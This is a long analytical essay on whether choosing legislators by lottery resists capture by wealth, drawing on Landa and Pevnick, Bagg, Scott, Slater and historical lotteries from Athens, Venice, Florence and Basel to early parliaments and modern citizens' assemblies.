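A company can influence members without offering them anything illegal. Landa and Pevnick describe a trade group that becomes known for giving well-paid jobs to former legislators who were helpful. Current members can see this and infer that helping the group could get them a job too, without any conversation that a prosecutor could use. Replacing members often makes each one a poor investment, but the trade group would keep its reputation, and every new intake would hear about it. If a water legislature were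 divided 250 to 200 against an industry, the industry would need to change 26 votes. Hiring those 26 members as consultants after they left, at $150,000 a year each, would cost $3.9 million a year.

Elected politicians take such jobs too, but Landa and Pevnick think the wish for re-election limits how far they will go against their voters. A member chosen by lot knows that the term will end however they vote. This difference matters on well-known issues. On a technical clause that no voter will hear about, the fear of losing an election does little to restrain a politician, and a senator who plans to retire has no such fear. The restraint is therefore weakest on obscure legislation, where capture is probably worst.

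The lottery's defenders could appeal to civic duty instead. Landa and Pevnick accept that some members would behave well, but expect that many would not. They point out that one person's honesty does little to keep the whole system honest, so even someone who prefers an honest system may decide to profit from the position. Severe punishments, which many historical lotteries used, would lead cautious people to refuse to serve. Their replacements would be bolder and more interested in politics, even if they matched them in age, sex and income. Compulsory service would solve this, but Landa and Pevnick think forcing people into a job with severe penalties comes uncomfortably close to *The Hunger Games*.

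Even if the members resemble the public, holding office gives them interests that the public doesn't share, such as raising their own salaries and pensions. A separate body could set their pay, but nobody can take away their power to do favours for a company.

Many countries restrict the jobs that politicians may take after leaving office. Umbers recommends such restrictions, along with a ban on owning company shares while in office, as reforms to elected government. The job restrictions would be harder to apply to people chosen by lot. After three years in a water legislature, a member's new knowledge would be worth most to water companies, and an engineer who had worked for one might have no other employer nearby. A ban strict enough to stop companies from rewarding members with jobs could end her career, so the state would have to compensate her.

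Sortition has a clearer advantage over election in allowing secret ballots, which stop a briber from checking how a member voted. Voters need to know how their representatives voted to judge them at the next election, so an elected legislature can't keep its votes secret without weakening its main form of accountability. Members chosen by lot will never face an election, so they could vote in secret. However, secrecy would also prevent journalists from spotting a member who takes the company's side every time.

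### After the vote

Guerrero complains in the UVA Law interview that elected officials have ignored some assemblies' strong recommendations on climate change. Making assemblies' decisions binding would prevent this but give people more reason to capture them, which Landa and Pevnick see as a second trade-off. Limiting an assembly's powers doesn't avoid this trade-off. For example, the political theorist John McCormick would let a randomly chosen body veto one act of Congress during its one-year term. Congress could respond by splitting a large programme into many small bills, so that the veto would stop only one of them.

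An industry that lost a binding vote could try to influence the people from whom the next members will be drawn. Landa and Pevnick expect energy companies to keep trying to shape public opinion about climate change under a lottery. Guerrero replies that advertisements can make a candidate likeable but give people little guidance on the details of a law. Landa and Pevnick answer that wealthy groups could promote a general ideology and celebrate the members who champion it. Both seem partly right, since advertisements won't teach people how to weaken a pollution permit but might convince them that environmental rules destroy jobs.

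A campaign to sway public opinion is less attractive to donors when members are chosen by lottery than when they are elected. Election donors can concentrate on a few close races, where a small change in opinion may decide the seat. A lottery draws from the whole population, so the same money has to move opinion everywhere. Shifting national opinion by five percentage points would change the expected views of only seven or eight of the next 150 members of a single legislature. An elected body would struggle to copy this advantage, although proportional representation would provide some of it.

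Elected parties have an advantage here, because the party that passed a law is usually still around to defend it, while members chosen by lot go home and have no organisation to speak for them. Publicly funded media, which Umbers also suggests, would help either system resist a misleading campaign.

Large companies can also influence policy without persuading anyone. Umbers, drawing on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, points out that governments need businesses to invest and employ people. If a new tax would lead manufacturers to move abroad, responsible lawmakers have to consider that however they came to office, so choosing them by lottery would do little about this kind of power.

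### Bagg's case for oversight juries

Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), accepts much of the case against a legislature chosen by lot, but thinks a lottery would work well for a different job. He argues that a legislature's work is open-ended, since people disagree about what it should address, and that its decisions affect one another. Money for water pipes can't go to hospitals, and a rule about fertiliser changes farming as well as rivers. Bagg believes most people can handle hard political questions in the right setting, but that even the most gifted would need years of training to form independent views on everything a legislature considers.

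Such long training gives the trainers a lot of power. They choose which topics come first, which experts speak and how to frame the options. Regulators who depend on an industry for information often end up favouring it even without taking bribes, which scholars call information capture. Bagg sees no reason to expect novices to resist this better than professionals do. Lobbyists would make extraordinary efforts to influence the trainers.

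Bagg doesn't think that redesigning the legislature would solve the problem. With longer terms, members would form factions, build careers and absorb the outlook of those around them. With shorter terms, they would depend even more on their trainers. Members of single-issue legislatures have less to learn, but somebody must still divide money between water and health, and Bagg expects facilitators to do this behind the scenes. Guerrero gives such coordination to other assemblies, whose members would then need the broad training that his single-issue design tries to avoid. Bagg prefers a lottery-chosen chamber alongside an elected one, because parties at least argue about the agenda in public, but he still expects the lottery-chosen members to follow the parties' lead on complicated laws.

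Bagg argues that the manipulation would continue for as long as the legislature existed and would keep reducing the benefits that might otherwise justify these risks. His reasoning is persuasive about where the danger lies, but it can't establish how large it is. Elected politicians also vote on many subjects they barely understand, with guidance from staff and lobbyists, and nobody has measured whether well-trained novices would do worse.

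Bagg's alternative is the citizen oversight jury, a small, randomly chosen body that judges one narrow question about officials' conduct or decisions. He thinks random selection suits this work because powerful interests can't influence who serves, and because the jurors have no political careers to protect and don't share the assumptions of the political class. The task has a precedent in Athens, where randomly chosen citizens audited certain officials when they left office.

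The process resembles a trial. A case might begin when an outside group with the right to appeal challenges an official decision, or automatically when a decision is large enough. The state then draws jurors from the population and requires them to serve for a few days or weeks at most. Advocates for each side present evidence on a yes-or-no question, usually whether officials favoured a private interest at the public's expense. The jurors apply a standard of proof that lawmakers set in advance. If they find against the officials, the law may let them cancel the decision or may require further review by judges, experts or legislators.

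In one of Bagg's examples, lawmakers could require a jury for every defence contract above a certain value and define the public interest as the lowest cost for a given service. The challengers would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the winning company had actively manipulated the officials. For a large merger, lawmakers might choose a looser test of only whether the deal harmed the public, whatever the companies intended. In both cases the jurors can accept the existing law and decide whether officials misused it. For example, they can recognise that a telecoms company shouldn't bribe an auctioneer without knowing the best way to auction broadcasting frequencies.

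The short, narrow task also permits safeguards that legislatures can't easily use. Courts already protect jurors with anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial. A person can remain anonymous far more easily for two weeks than for three years, and voters can't choose an anonymous candidate. Compulsory service is much easier to justify for two weeks, and it avoids relying on volunteers, who may differ from the people who decline. Because openly partisan advocates supply most of the information, the jurors depend less on supposedly neutral staff.

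A narrow question can still involve difficult evidence. A merger case may turn on competing economic forecasts, and the companies can usually afford better lawyers and witnesses than their opponents. Bagg suggests that oversight juries could be combined with existing schemes that reimburse successful challengers, but a poor group would still have to raise the money before knowing whether it would win. He also admits that elected lawmakers might design the juries in a biased way. He worries most that another body with veto power could block progressive reforms and protect existing arrangements. He considers the idea worth testing but doesn't claim to have shown that it works.

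### A water assembly and a regulated industry

Suppose that a water legislature in Guerrero's system is deciding whether to adopt a new limit on an industrial solvent in rivers, which would cost chemical companies $200 million a year. Packing the poll would cost the companies $3 million, and rewarding 26 former members would cost $3.9 million. The total is less than the cost of complying with the limit for two weeks, so the companies could afford to try both even with a fairly small chance of success.

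Suppose that an elected legislature has already adopted the limit, and the environmental agency exempts one factory from it. Residents downstream appeal to an oversight jury, which must decide whether the agency favoured the factory at the public's expense. The companies have ways to influence both bodies, but they have much less opportunity to influence the jury.

| Stage | Water legislature | Oversight jury |
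|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Submit many rival proposals and pack the citizens' poll | Lobby beforehand over who may appeal and what they must prove |
| Briefing | Fund experts and influence staff over a long period of study | Hire better lawyers and witnesses for a short hearing |
| Members | Cultivate 450 known people for three years and reward them later | Try to find and bribe or threaten a few anonymous people within weeks |
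| Aftermath | Press officials to delay, and campaign before the next intake | Ask the agency to exempt the factory again on better grounds |

The jury also has far less power, because it can cancel the exemption but can't tighten the limit. If the companies had already persuaded the legislature to set a weak limit, the factory could keep polluting legally, and the residents would have no misconduct to prove. The companies might also use a jury themselves, by claiming that the agency had adopted a strict rule to please an environmental group.

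Oversight juries could therefore protect a good law from captured officials, but they couldn't ensure that the legislature passed one. If juries made it harder for companies to win favours from the agency, the companies would have more reason to seek a weaker law from the legislature, whose elected members would still need campaign donations.

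## Whether an equal chance of office gives citizens equal political power

Even if lobbyists could influence a legislature chosen by lot as easily as an elected one, the lottery might still be fairer, because a cleaner and a banker would have the same chance of a seat. Whether they would also have equal political power depends on what citizens are supposed to have in equal amounts.

### Office, votes and influence

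Political equality could mean that citizens have an equal chance to hold office, an equal say in who holds it, or equal influence on policy. Elections give citizens unequal chances of holding office. Manual and clerical workers made up half the French workforce in 2013 but only 3 percent of members of parliament, according to Dimitri Courant's chapter in Gastil and Wright's *Legislature by Lot* (2019). A lottery among the workforce would give them about 290 of the 577 seats in the National Assembly, compared with about 17 at 3 percent.

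Elections distribute the say in who holds office much more equally than the chance of holding it, because every adult has one vote. Donors can still affect who runs and what voters hear. A lottery also makes citizens equal in their say over who holds office, but only because none of them has any.

For anyone worried about the political power of wealth, equal influence on policy matters most, and elections are a crude tool that falls short of it. Zakaras quotes Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, who point out that governments make thousands of decisions while citizens have only the vote to control them. A lottery gives the few people it selects a great deal of influence and everyone else very little, though it doesn't favour the rich in selecting them.

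Guerrero's 12 percent lifetime chance of serving is much higher than the chance of swinging an election, but a member who serves shares each decision with the other members. If public support for a proposal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, one member of a 450-seat legislature has a 1 in 450 chance of casting the deciding vote. An American adult's chance of being in that legislature at any given time is 450 in 260 million. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 260 million, the same as the chance of casting the deciding vote in a referendum where all 260 million adults take part. Adding seats doesn't change this, because it lowers each member's chance of casting the deciding vote in the same proportion as it raises each adult's chance of being a member.

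On this simple model, a lottery gives people no more voting power than a referendum would. It concentrates the same power in people who have time to study the question. They may well make better laws as a result, but their greater competence doesn't make citizens' political power more equal.

### Scott's argument from fair value

Scott bases his case for lottocracy on Rawls's standard of fair value. He asks which legislature people would choose if they knew how modern Western societies work, but not whether they themselves were rich, poor or members of a minority.

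He thinks they would reject elections, because even after reform wealth and social standing would still give some people a better chance of office. A group that is always outnumbered may never win a seat. On Scott's reading of Rawls, better government for everyone would not justify this inequality. The inequality would have to increase the political liberty of those who have the least of it. A lottery requires no such justification because everyone has the same chance.

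Scott also responds to doubts that ordinary people could do the job. Rawls assumes that every citizen has a sense of justice. Scott argues that if we trust people to judge whether laws are just, we should regard them as at least minimally capable of making laws. He concludes that lottocracy "weakly dominates" elections, meaning that it is as good or better in every relevant respect.

This argument is convincing about office but less convincing about influence, the other half of Rawls's standard. Scott admits that the media and advocacy groups would still give some people outsized influence under a lottery, so it would differ from elections only in degree. He expects capture to be harder and more expensive, but that depends on lobbyists having less success with newcomers than with politicians, and nobody has shown that they would.

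His point about minorities also proves less than it seems to. A lottery would give a group with 10 percent of the population about 45 of 450 seats, and the other 405 members could outvote it every time. Proportional representation would give the group about as many seats, but its party could trade votes on one bill for support on another, which 45 strangers without a party would find much harder.

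### Most people never serve, and some can't accept

Fair value depends on how citizens' political power compares, so a lottery that gives everyone the same 1 in 1,400 chance of a federal seat can meet it even if most people never serve. But a system in which no citizen had any power would also pass a purely comparative test. Rawls rules this out by requiring political liberties to be real as well as equal. Scott therefore has to show that a small chance of office can adequately replace a vote.

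The chance was much larger in Athens. Owen and Smith (2018) emphasise in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* that equality there depended on short terms and taking turns. Each year the Council of 500 had room for about one in sixty of the city's roughly 30,000 citizens. Guerrero's twenty legislatures would contain about one in 29,000 American adults. They would need more than four million members to match the Athenian share.

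Scott also treats an equal chance in the draw as an equal chance of office. Suppose 60 percent of rich people accept a seat when the lottery picks them, but only 30 percent of poor people do. A rich person is then twice as likely to serve in the legislature. In Rawls's terms, rich and poor people have the same liberty, but it is worth less to someone who can't afford to leave home for three years.

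Good pay would narrow the gap. In *Proportional Non-Voter Sortition*, the political theorists Carlsen Häggrot and Destri point out that many people could not otherwise get a legislator's income and status. The poor may therefore be less likely to refuse a paid seat than to skip an unpaid meeting. But Courant thinks some people decline because they don't feel worthy, and a salary may not change that. He sees advantages in compulsory service, partly because it would bring these people in. Carlsen Häggrot and Destri would keep the right to refuse, since members have to spend long periods away from their families and interrupt their careers.

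When poor people decline to serve, organisers can use quotas to fill their places with other poor people. This restores the group's share of seats but doesn't help a woman who had to refuse because nobody else could look after her mother.

### Losing the vote

Lafont and Urbinati think a lottery is the wrong way to distribute political power. Scott quotes their principle, from *The Lottocratic Mentality*, that a lottery is fair only "when it is not possible to provide the good in question to everyone". He replies that public office is this kind of good, because only a few people can hold it. He is right about office, but every citizen can have a vote. Abolishing elections would take that vote from everyone and give the few people chosen by lottery much more power than a vote provides.

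Losing the vote would also affect the influence of wealth, because the vote is the one political resource that a poor citizen has in the same quantity as a billionaire. Without elections, people outside the legislature could still lobby, advertise, fund research and organise protests, but money helps with all of these. A lottery would stop the rich from funding election campaigns, but it would also take away the votes that made those campaigns compete for poor citizens' support.

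Lafont objects that citizens' assemblies require the public to "blindly defer" to their members. Members study a subject and often change their minds, which supporters usually count as a strength. But the more members learn, the less their conclusions may resemble the views of people outside, who haven't heard the evidence and can't vote the members out. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, Lafont warns citizens against seeking better results faster by "leaving their fellow citizens behind".

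Saying that citizens would defer "blindly" to an assembly overstates the problem. A contributor to Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests pairing the assembly with an elected house, so that the public could scrutinise bills when they reached that house. People can also have good reasons to trust an assembly, such as published evidence and a record of sensible decisions. Voters already defer to politicians on nearly every bill, and Scott doubts that elections do much to hold those politicians to account. Still, a party that cuts pensions has to face pensioners at the next election, so it has a reason to explain itself.

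Scott would restore some public control through recall votes, votes to approve members when they take office, and annual votes in which citizens rank the subjects each legislature should address. These would bring campaigns back. A chemical company could fund the recall of a troublesome member of the water legislature, who would have no party or campaign fund to fight back with. It could also advertise to keep river pollution low in the ranking. The vote on priorities seems the safest, because no member's seat depends on it. But each vote he adds would weaken the protection from campaign money that made the lottery attractive.

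### Opposition and mass movements

Elections also give discontented people something to join. Greene points out that a protest vote can express dissatisfaction and change a party's platform at the same time, and thinks Guerrero misses this by assessing each benefit separately. Like John Stuart Mill, she believes that government benefits from organised opposition, even from people who only obstruct, because opposition keeps a deliberating group from drifting into mediocre agreement. She adds that the interests of some groups, such as people with property and people without it, really do conflict. She sees no obvious outlet for mass movements under a lottery, and fears that this could make a society less stable.

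Poorer people have particular reason to worry about this, since their main political advantage is their numbers, and they need organisations to turn numbers into power. Carlsen Häggrot and Destri recall that Europe's mass parties once put much effort into mobilising workers and women who had just gained the vote.

In Greene's account, Guerrero replies that a single-issue legislature would give reasonable disagreements a better public hearing than an election would, and that losers could accept defeat if they thought the system fair. He could also point to rotation. Suppose a movement raises public support for rent control from 45 to 55 percent. In a legislature that replaces a third of its members every year, supporters would on average hold 48 percent of the seats after one intake, 52 percent after two and 55 percent after three, without the movement founding a party or funding candidates.

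Under sortition, a group would gain no extra influence from strong feelings. Tenants who care only about rent would have no more weight than people with a mild opinion, and nobody could promise the tenants' support on taxes in return for rent control.

Courant considers the absence of party competition an advantage of sortition. In 1968 the French parliament chose a lottery for a council that represents soldiers on matters such as pay and working conditions, largely because it feared that election campaigns would divide the army. But an army needs unity more than a legislature does, and some citizens, such as landlords and tenants, have interests that really conflict.

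### Citizens as tokens of their group

In a paper whose abstract The Living Library reprints, Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman object that lottocrats would disenfranchise nearly everyone while promising them that someone demographically similar will hold power. They see something morally wrong in treating individuals as tokens of their groups, even if demographics predict political opinions well.

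Supporters of lotteries can reply that shared experience helps people notice problems, without assuming that everyone in a group thinks alike. *Politics of Emancipation*, for example, argues that representatives chosen by lot would be more willing and able than elected ones to criticise social norms that hold women back. Guerrero doesn't expect members from minorities to speak for their groups. According to Greene, he says that nobody in a lottocracy would have to use power on their group's behalf or even feel that they should.

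These are good reasons to want a varied assembly, but they don't show that a person has power because someone similar does. Scott can avoid the objection because his argument depends on each individual's chance of being drawn. He would lose this defence if he still called the result equal after organisers replaced poor people who declined to serve with other poor people.

### Slater's argument about rule by AI

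Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that judging political systems by their results, as Guerrero largely does, could justify getting rid of human lawmakers. He imagines an AI called Landru that learns what people want from surveys and social media, gives everyone's views equal weight, and designs policies that people generally agree are far better than those of politicians. It can respond immediately when opinion changes and doesn't need years to learn a subject. Politicians copy its proposals, and eventually the public votes to let it decide everything.

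Slater argues that authorisation matters as well as responsiveness and good government. If it didn't, he says, a society that could build Landru ought to use it. An assistant who orders new furniture without permission wrongs the employer, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture later. Slater connects authorisation to autonomy, which the philosopher Ben Colburn defines as deciding what is valuable and living by decisions for which one is responsible. People under Landru might like all their laws, but they wouldn't have made them, and Slater says the same of people under a legislature chosen by lot.

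He acknowledges that Guerrero doesn't claim that only these two standards matter. A lottocrat can also point out that citizens still make the laws in a lottocracy, and that any of them could be chosen next, while Landru leaves no citizen with power. This difference is real, but Scott can't explain it by equality alone, because everyone under Landru has the same chance of office, which is zero. To prefer the lottery, he has to say that taking a turn at ruling is valuable in itself, and then it matters a great deal how rarely the turn comes.

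Slater's remedy is to have an assembly or an AI draft laws and the public ratify them, much as Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion led to a referendum. The votes would have to be regular, and voters would need to know the reasons for a proposal. An AI would therefore have to explain its choices in terms that at least some people could understand and pass on to others. Ratification would restore the public's power to refuse a law, but it would also give donors campaigns to fund, and they could concentrate their money on the laws they most wanted to defeat.

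### An elected chamber beside an allotted one

In *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition* (2020), Arash Abizadeh thinks that neither elections nor lotteries can do everything a democracy needs. Elections let people act politically and hold representatives to account, but they conflict with equality and impartiality. Lotteries have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. He would keep an elected chamber and turn Canada's Senate, whose members the prime minister in effect appoints, into a chamber whose members are chosen by lot. Vandamme and Verret-Hamelin, in *A Randomly Selected Chamber*, also propose a second chamber chosen by lot and would leave the elected chamber's powers unchanged.

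This design answers several objections, since everyone keeps a vote and movements keep parties to work through. But it also keeps campaign donations, and how much they could achieve would depend on whether donors wanted to pass a law or stop one. Suppose an industry has a 60 percent chance of getting its way in the elected chamber and an independent 20 percent chance in the allotted one. To win a tax break it needs both chambers, so its chance is 12 percent, down from 60 percent with the elected chamber alone. To stop a pollution limit it needs only one, so its chance rises from 60 to 68 percent. Canada already has a second chamber, so reforming it would not create an extra veto, but a single-chamber country that added one would give industry another place to block laws.

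The elected chamber might also undermine the allotted one. A commenter on Equality by Lot's *Abizadeh* (2021) approves of Abizadeh's plan to shield allotted members from lobbyists and elected partisans, but expects politicians to discredit them as "hair dressers and store clerks" when the chambers disagree. In *Why Hybrid Bicameralism Is Not Right for Sortition* (2018), Terrill Bouricius, a former Vermont legislator, opposes combining the two kinds of chamber at all and considers the supposed benefits of keeping partisan elections illusory.

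Another commenter would avoid the rivalry by letting the elected chamber propose laws and the allotted chamber choose between them. The idea comes from the seventeenth-century writer James Harrington's example of two girls sharing a cake, in which one cuts and the other chooses a piece, so the first has a reason to cut fairly. This works only if the allotted chamber has a real choice. If the same donors fund everyone who can make a proposal, they may be satisfied whichever proposal the chamber chooses.

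### Seats for people who don't vote

Carlsen Häggrot and Destri would hold a lottery only among people who didn't vote. In the simplest version, if a third of citizens abstain, randomly chosen non-voters get a third of the seats, with the same powers and terms as elected members. A country could choose a lower ratio, such as half a percentage point of seats for each point of abstention. Every citizen would either vote or be entered in the lottery. Citizens who disliked the members chosen by lottery could reduce their number by voting in the next election, which gives the public more control than Guerrero's system does.

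Poorer citizens would probably gain, because they abstain more often. Carlsen Häggrot and Destri cite research across many countries that found the median voter is to the right of the median citizen. They also expect parties to try harder to win over people who find politics remote or dislike every party. Parties have little reason to do so at present, since new policies might drive away their existing supporters, but they would have more reason if they lost seats when people abstained.

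The rule would also make it less effective to spend campaign money on discouraging an opponent's supporters from voting. Suppose that a 600-seat parliament uses proportional representation, and that 30 percent of citizens vote for party A, 40 percent vote for party B and the other 30 percent do not vote. A's donors then pay for attack advertisements that persuade B supporters amounting to 15 percent of all citizens not to vote. Under ordinary rules, A would rise from 257 seats to 327 and win a majority. With seats for non-voters, A would have 180 seats before and after the advertisements, and the 90 seats that B lost would be filled by lottery.

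However, parties would still need money to win votes for themselves, and the allotted members could become valuable to lobbyists. With 200 of the 600 seats filled by lot, a government would need three-quarters of the elected members for a majority, unless it won over allotted members, who might belong to no party. Carlsen Häggrot and Destri expect parties to do this by offering policies that non-voters want, as long as anti-corruption rules are effective. They think allotted members would be too unpredictable for parties to rely on. But a lobbyist who needs five votes on one clause doesn't need lasting loyalty, and allotted members would vote on every subject for a full parliamentary term.

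## What real bodies chosen by lot show about resisting wealth and faction

Rich families have faced lotteries for public office before, and historians know a good deal about how they responded. In Athens, Florence and Basel, people chosen by lot controlled courts, taxes or wars, so their decisions were worth buying. Modern assemblies are better documented, but most only give advice.

### Athens and the bribed jury

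In a symposium on Landemore's *Open Democracy*, the political scientist Daniela Cammack describes how the Athenian lotteries worked. Citizens volunteered for a yearly local draw for the Council of 500, which prepared business for the mass assembly. They could also volunteer for a daily draw to judge court cases in panels of several hundred. Any citizen could attend the assembly, and about a fifth went to a typical meeting. Anyone who won over the council therefore still had to persuade thousands of people who had not been chosen by lot.

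Women, slaves and resident foreigners, who together made up most of the adult population, could not enter these draws. The lotteries seem to have selected male citizens from all economic groups. The city paid jurors and councillors, which helped men who couldn't afford to lose a day's work.

The *Constitution of the Athenians*, usually attributed to Aristotle or his school, names Anytus, a rich general, as the first man to bribe a jury, in about 409 BC. The Athenians later assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of the trial, so that nobody knew in advance whom to bribe. A briber who knew the names on a jury of 501 could secure a majority with 251 bribes, but if officials drew the jury that morning from a list of 6,000, he would need to pay about half the list.

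Bagg cites Oliver Dowlen's argument that the Athenians adopted lotteries mainly to stop anyone from using office to build a following. He thinks most historical lotteries had a similar purpose, and that making office-holders resemble the public mattered much less. The Italian republics fit this description well.

### Venice and Florence

From 1268 to 1797, Venice chose its head of state, the Doge, through ten rounds of lots and votes (Molinari 2018, *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*). Officials drew 30 members of the Great Council by lot, then drew nine of those 30. The nine elected 40 people, each of whom needed seven votes. Further draws and votes produced groups of 12, 25, 9, 45, 11 and finally 41 people, who elected the Doge with at least 25 votes. No family could have two members in the same group.

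Molinari analyses a simpler system with one draw and one vote. A faction with 40 percent of a large council always loses a majority vote of the council. If nine members drawn by lot decide by simple majority, the faction has a 27 percent chance of holding at least five places and winning. The chance rises to 36 percent if seven votes are needed and, as Molinari assumes, each side's chance of winning a deadlock equals its share of the nine members. A minority's chance can never exceed its share of the council. She suggests that this fairer distribution of power helped keep Venice stable. Bribery also becomes less rewarding, because a few extra supporters only improve a faction's odds, while in a direct vote they may turn defeat into victory.

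All of this protected the families inside the Great Council from each other. *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that merchants who had grown rich from long-distance trade used their wealth to turn Venice into an oligarchy. Membership of the council became largely hereditary after 1297. The lottery continued for another five centuries without giving most Venetians any chance of office.

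According to Brown University Library, Florence introduced its lottery in 1328 after decades of civic strife. Neighbourhoods and guilds proposed names, and a commission of current office-holders and 80 prominent citizens voted on them. The approved names went into bags, from which officials drew the members of the city's three highest offices. Terms lasted two to four months, so the city had to fill 150 places each year. Officials rejected anyone who was too young, owed taxes or had served recently.

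Belloc and colleagues matched the records of 34,546 draws between 1393 and 1479 with tax assessments. Until the 1420s, the draws look close to random. A man's surname had little to do with how often his name was drawn. Officeholders were slightly wealthier, but this link disappeared when the researchers isolated the effect of luck in the draw.

Then wars with Milan and Lucca drained the treasury, and the Republic asked rich citizens for loans. The banker Cosimo de' Medici and his brother Lorenzo supplied 28 percent of the money it borrowed from them between 1427 and 1434. A government close to a rival family exiled Cosimo in 1433, but the following year's draws brought some of his allies into office, and they recalled him.

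Cosimo kept the lottery but controlled the names in it. His allies used officials called *accoppiatori*, who could choose which approved citizens' names went into the bags for the top posts. From then on, among families whose loyalties are known, the only ones drawn significantly more often than expected belonged to the Medici faction.

Counting the families in office would not have revealed this. Seats were spread slightly more widely than before, and 145 families that had held no seats between 1393 and 1426 took about a fifth of them over the next thirty years. These newcomers were richer on average than the families already in office, and the Medici had let them in to win their support.

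Holding office also became more profitable. Between 1457 and 1479, each extra term in office was associated with a rise of about 4.5 percentiles in a man's wealth ranking, compared with about one percentile before the Medici. The city began paying higher interest to lenders from the Medici faction. Belloc and colleagues estimate that the regime diverted between 2.75 and 10.6 percent of direct taxes. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a third of the link between office and wealth came from exploiting office.

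The Medici captured the pool of names, one of the five points of influence. An inspector who checked only that officials drew the names fairly might have found nothing wrong. *The Medici's quiet coup* (Belloc, Drago and Galbiati, 2024) points out that the family never formally changed the constitution.

### Basel and the price of a seat

Basel's councils were already corrupt when the city turned to lotteries. Councillors served for life and mostly elected their own colleagues, and by 1666 the Burckhardt family held three of the four most important posts. *Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development* (Geweke and Rost, 2025) compares Basel with Zurich, a similar city whose great council rejected lotteries. A Zurich official complained in 1713 that a council seat cost between 1,000 and 1,500 pounds in bribes.

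In 1688 Basel began excluding a random third of the voters before each election. This often just made corruption more expensive. In a council of 64, a candidate had previously needed to bribe 33 members to be certain of winning. With 21 members excluded at random, he would have needed to bribe 43.

In 1718 the city went further and divided the remaining voters at random into three groups. Each group nominated one candidate, and a lot decided among the three. A family that controlled one group could buy only a one-in-three chance of the seat. From 1740 there were six groups and six candidates, which reduced the chance to one in six.

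Geweke and Rost collected data on 1,202 politicians from 1666 to 1794. After 1718, power was less concentrated in a few families on Basel's councils than on Zurich's. Basel's trade also grew faster, and its spending on infrastructure eventually overtook Zurich's. Merchants took seats on the most powerful council from rentiers, who lived off property and investments. One colonel complained about the "miserable merchants who are our Kings".

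Craftsmen were no more likely to reach the highest offices than before the lottery. It applied only to candidates whom the existing elite had nominated, and it made political careers so uncertain that many ambitious officials gave them up. Merchants could accept the uncertainty because they had businesses to return to. The reform therefore weakened a few families but left power with the wealthy.

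The comparison also covers only two cities. Basel adopted the lottery partly because of an earlier revolt and support from its clergy, so it may have been changing in other ways that Zurich was not. The claim that the lottery reduced family dominance is still fairly convincing, because that effect follows closely from how the lottery worked, but the economic results could have had many other causes.

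### Lotteries inside early parliaments

Some European parliaments once used lotteries to divide power among their own elected members. In *Bridging the Gap* (2019), Alexandra Cirone and Brenda Van Coppenolle study the budget committee of the French Third Republic, which rivalled the cabinet in influence. Each year, the Chamber of Deputies divided its roughly 580 members at random into 11 groups called *bureaux*. Each bureau met briefly, chose three deputies for the committee and dissolved.

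This made it hard for a narrow majority to win every seat. A disciplined party with 52 percent of the deputies could have won all 33 seats in a vote of the whole chamber. With the deputies split at random into 11 groups of about 53, it would have had a majority in about seven groups and won around 20 seats.

Cirone and Van Coppenolle gathered data on the deputies' jobs, ages, careers and party ties. Landowners and owners of capital, such as factories, made up between 10 and 30 percent of the chamber but on average less than 10 percent of the committee. Younger deputies and middle-class professionals were better represented. The professionals included lawyers, doctors and bankers, so the committee was not made up of poor people.

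These figures don't prove that the lottery kept the landowners out, since the other deputies might have preferred professionals. A better test came in 1910, when the chamber voted by 300 to 196 to let parties fill committee seats in proportion to their size. Cirone and Van Coppenolle compared the parliamentary term that began in 1906 with the one that began in 1910. After the reform, landowners and owners of capital were more likely to get a committee seat. Deputies who had recently switched parties were less likely to get one, which suggests that party leaders used the seats to reward loyalty.

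Cirone and Van Coppenolle conclude that the lottery had held back wealthy elites until organised parties were strong enough to abolish it. The voting partly supports this, since the well-organised Socialists and Conservatives backed the reform and the loosely organised Radicals opposed it. But small parties had another reason to want change. The Socialists held 19 percent of the chamber, so other deputies could outvote them in every bureau, while a proportional system guaranteed them about six seats. Landowners were also more common in parties on the right, so giving those parties their proportional share could have brought more landowners onto the committee even if no party favoured rich members. The study is stronger evidence that lotteries weaken party control than that they weaken the influence of wealth.

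Germany, Austria, Denmark and the Netherlands used similar procedures. In *Choosing the Framers*, Cirone and Van Coppenolle describe how France in 1789 and Denmark in 1848 used lotteries to help choose the people who drafted their constitutions. The Danes feared the radical, pro-democratic left would dominate, so their lottery restrained people who wanted to spread power more widely. Germany's procedure was less successful because parliamentary groups almost immediately began to influence the choices within each random group.

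The rise of parties may not explain every abolition. Zubek and van der Togt, in *Committees, Lotteries and Institutional Reform*, study the Dutch lower house between 1868 and 1888 and emphasise its need for better-informed committees. Random groups that keep changing build expertise poorly. Landa and Pevnick see the same trade-off in short terms of office, and it would exist even if no party wanted more power.

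### Morena's lottery for candidates

The Mexican party Morena used a lottery at an earlier stage, to choose candidates. Before the 2015 election, it put the names of about 3,000 vetted hopefuls into a drum and drew 200 of them to run, as Fox News reported at the time. Criminal gangs had sometimes placed their own people on party lists by offering to pay for their campaigns. Each name in the drum had about a one in 15 chance of being drawn, so a gang would need about 15 of its people in the drum to expect one candidacy.

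Morena's lottery protected places on the list from sale but did nothing about money in the election that followed. It also gave more power to whoever decided who could enter the draw. Local party meetings put forward most of the names, so a gang could try to pack them with supporters. A candidate drawn by lot would still depend on the party for a campaign and later a career.

### Modern assemblies and their results

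Modern assemblies draw from a much wider public than these older bodies did, but have much less power.

| Assembly | Members | Selection | Power | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, voting system, 2004 | 160 | Draw among volunteers, with a man and a woman from each district and two Indigenous members | Its proposal went to a referendum | The province |
| Ireland, abortion, 2016–17 | 99 | A polling company recruited people to match the population | Advised parliament | The Irish state |
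| France, climate, 2019–20 | 150 | Calls to random telephone numbers, then quotas | Advised the government | The French state |
| German-speaking Belgium, since 2019 | Council of 24, with separate assemblies of up to 50 | Assemblies come from a draw among residents, and the council mainly from past assembly members | The council chooses topics, and parliament must respond | The regional parliament |
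| France, children's schedules, 2025 | About 130 | Random invitations, then quotas | Advised the government | The French state |

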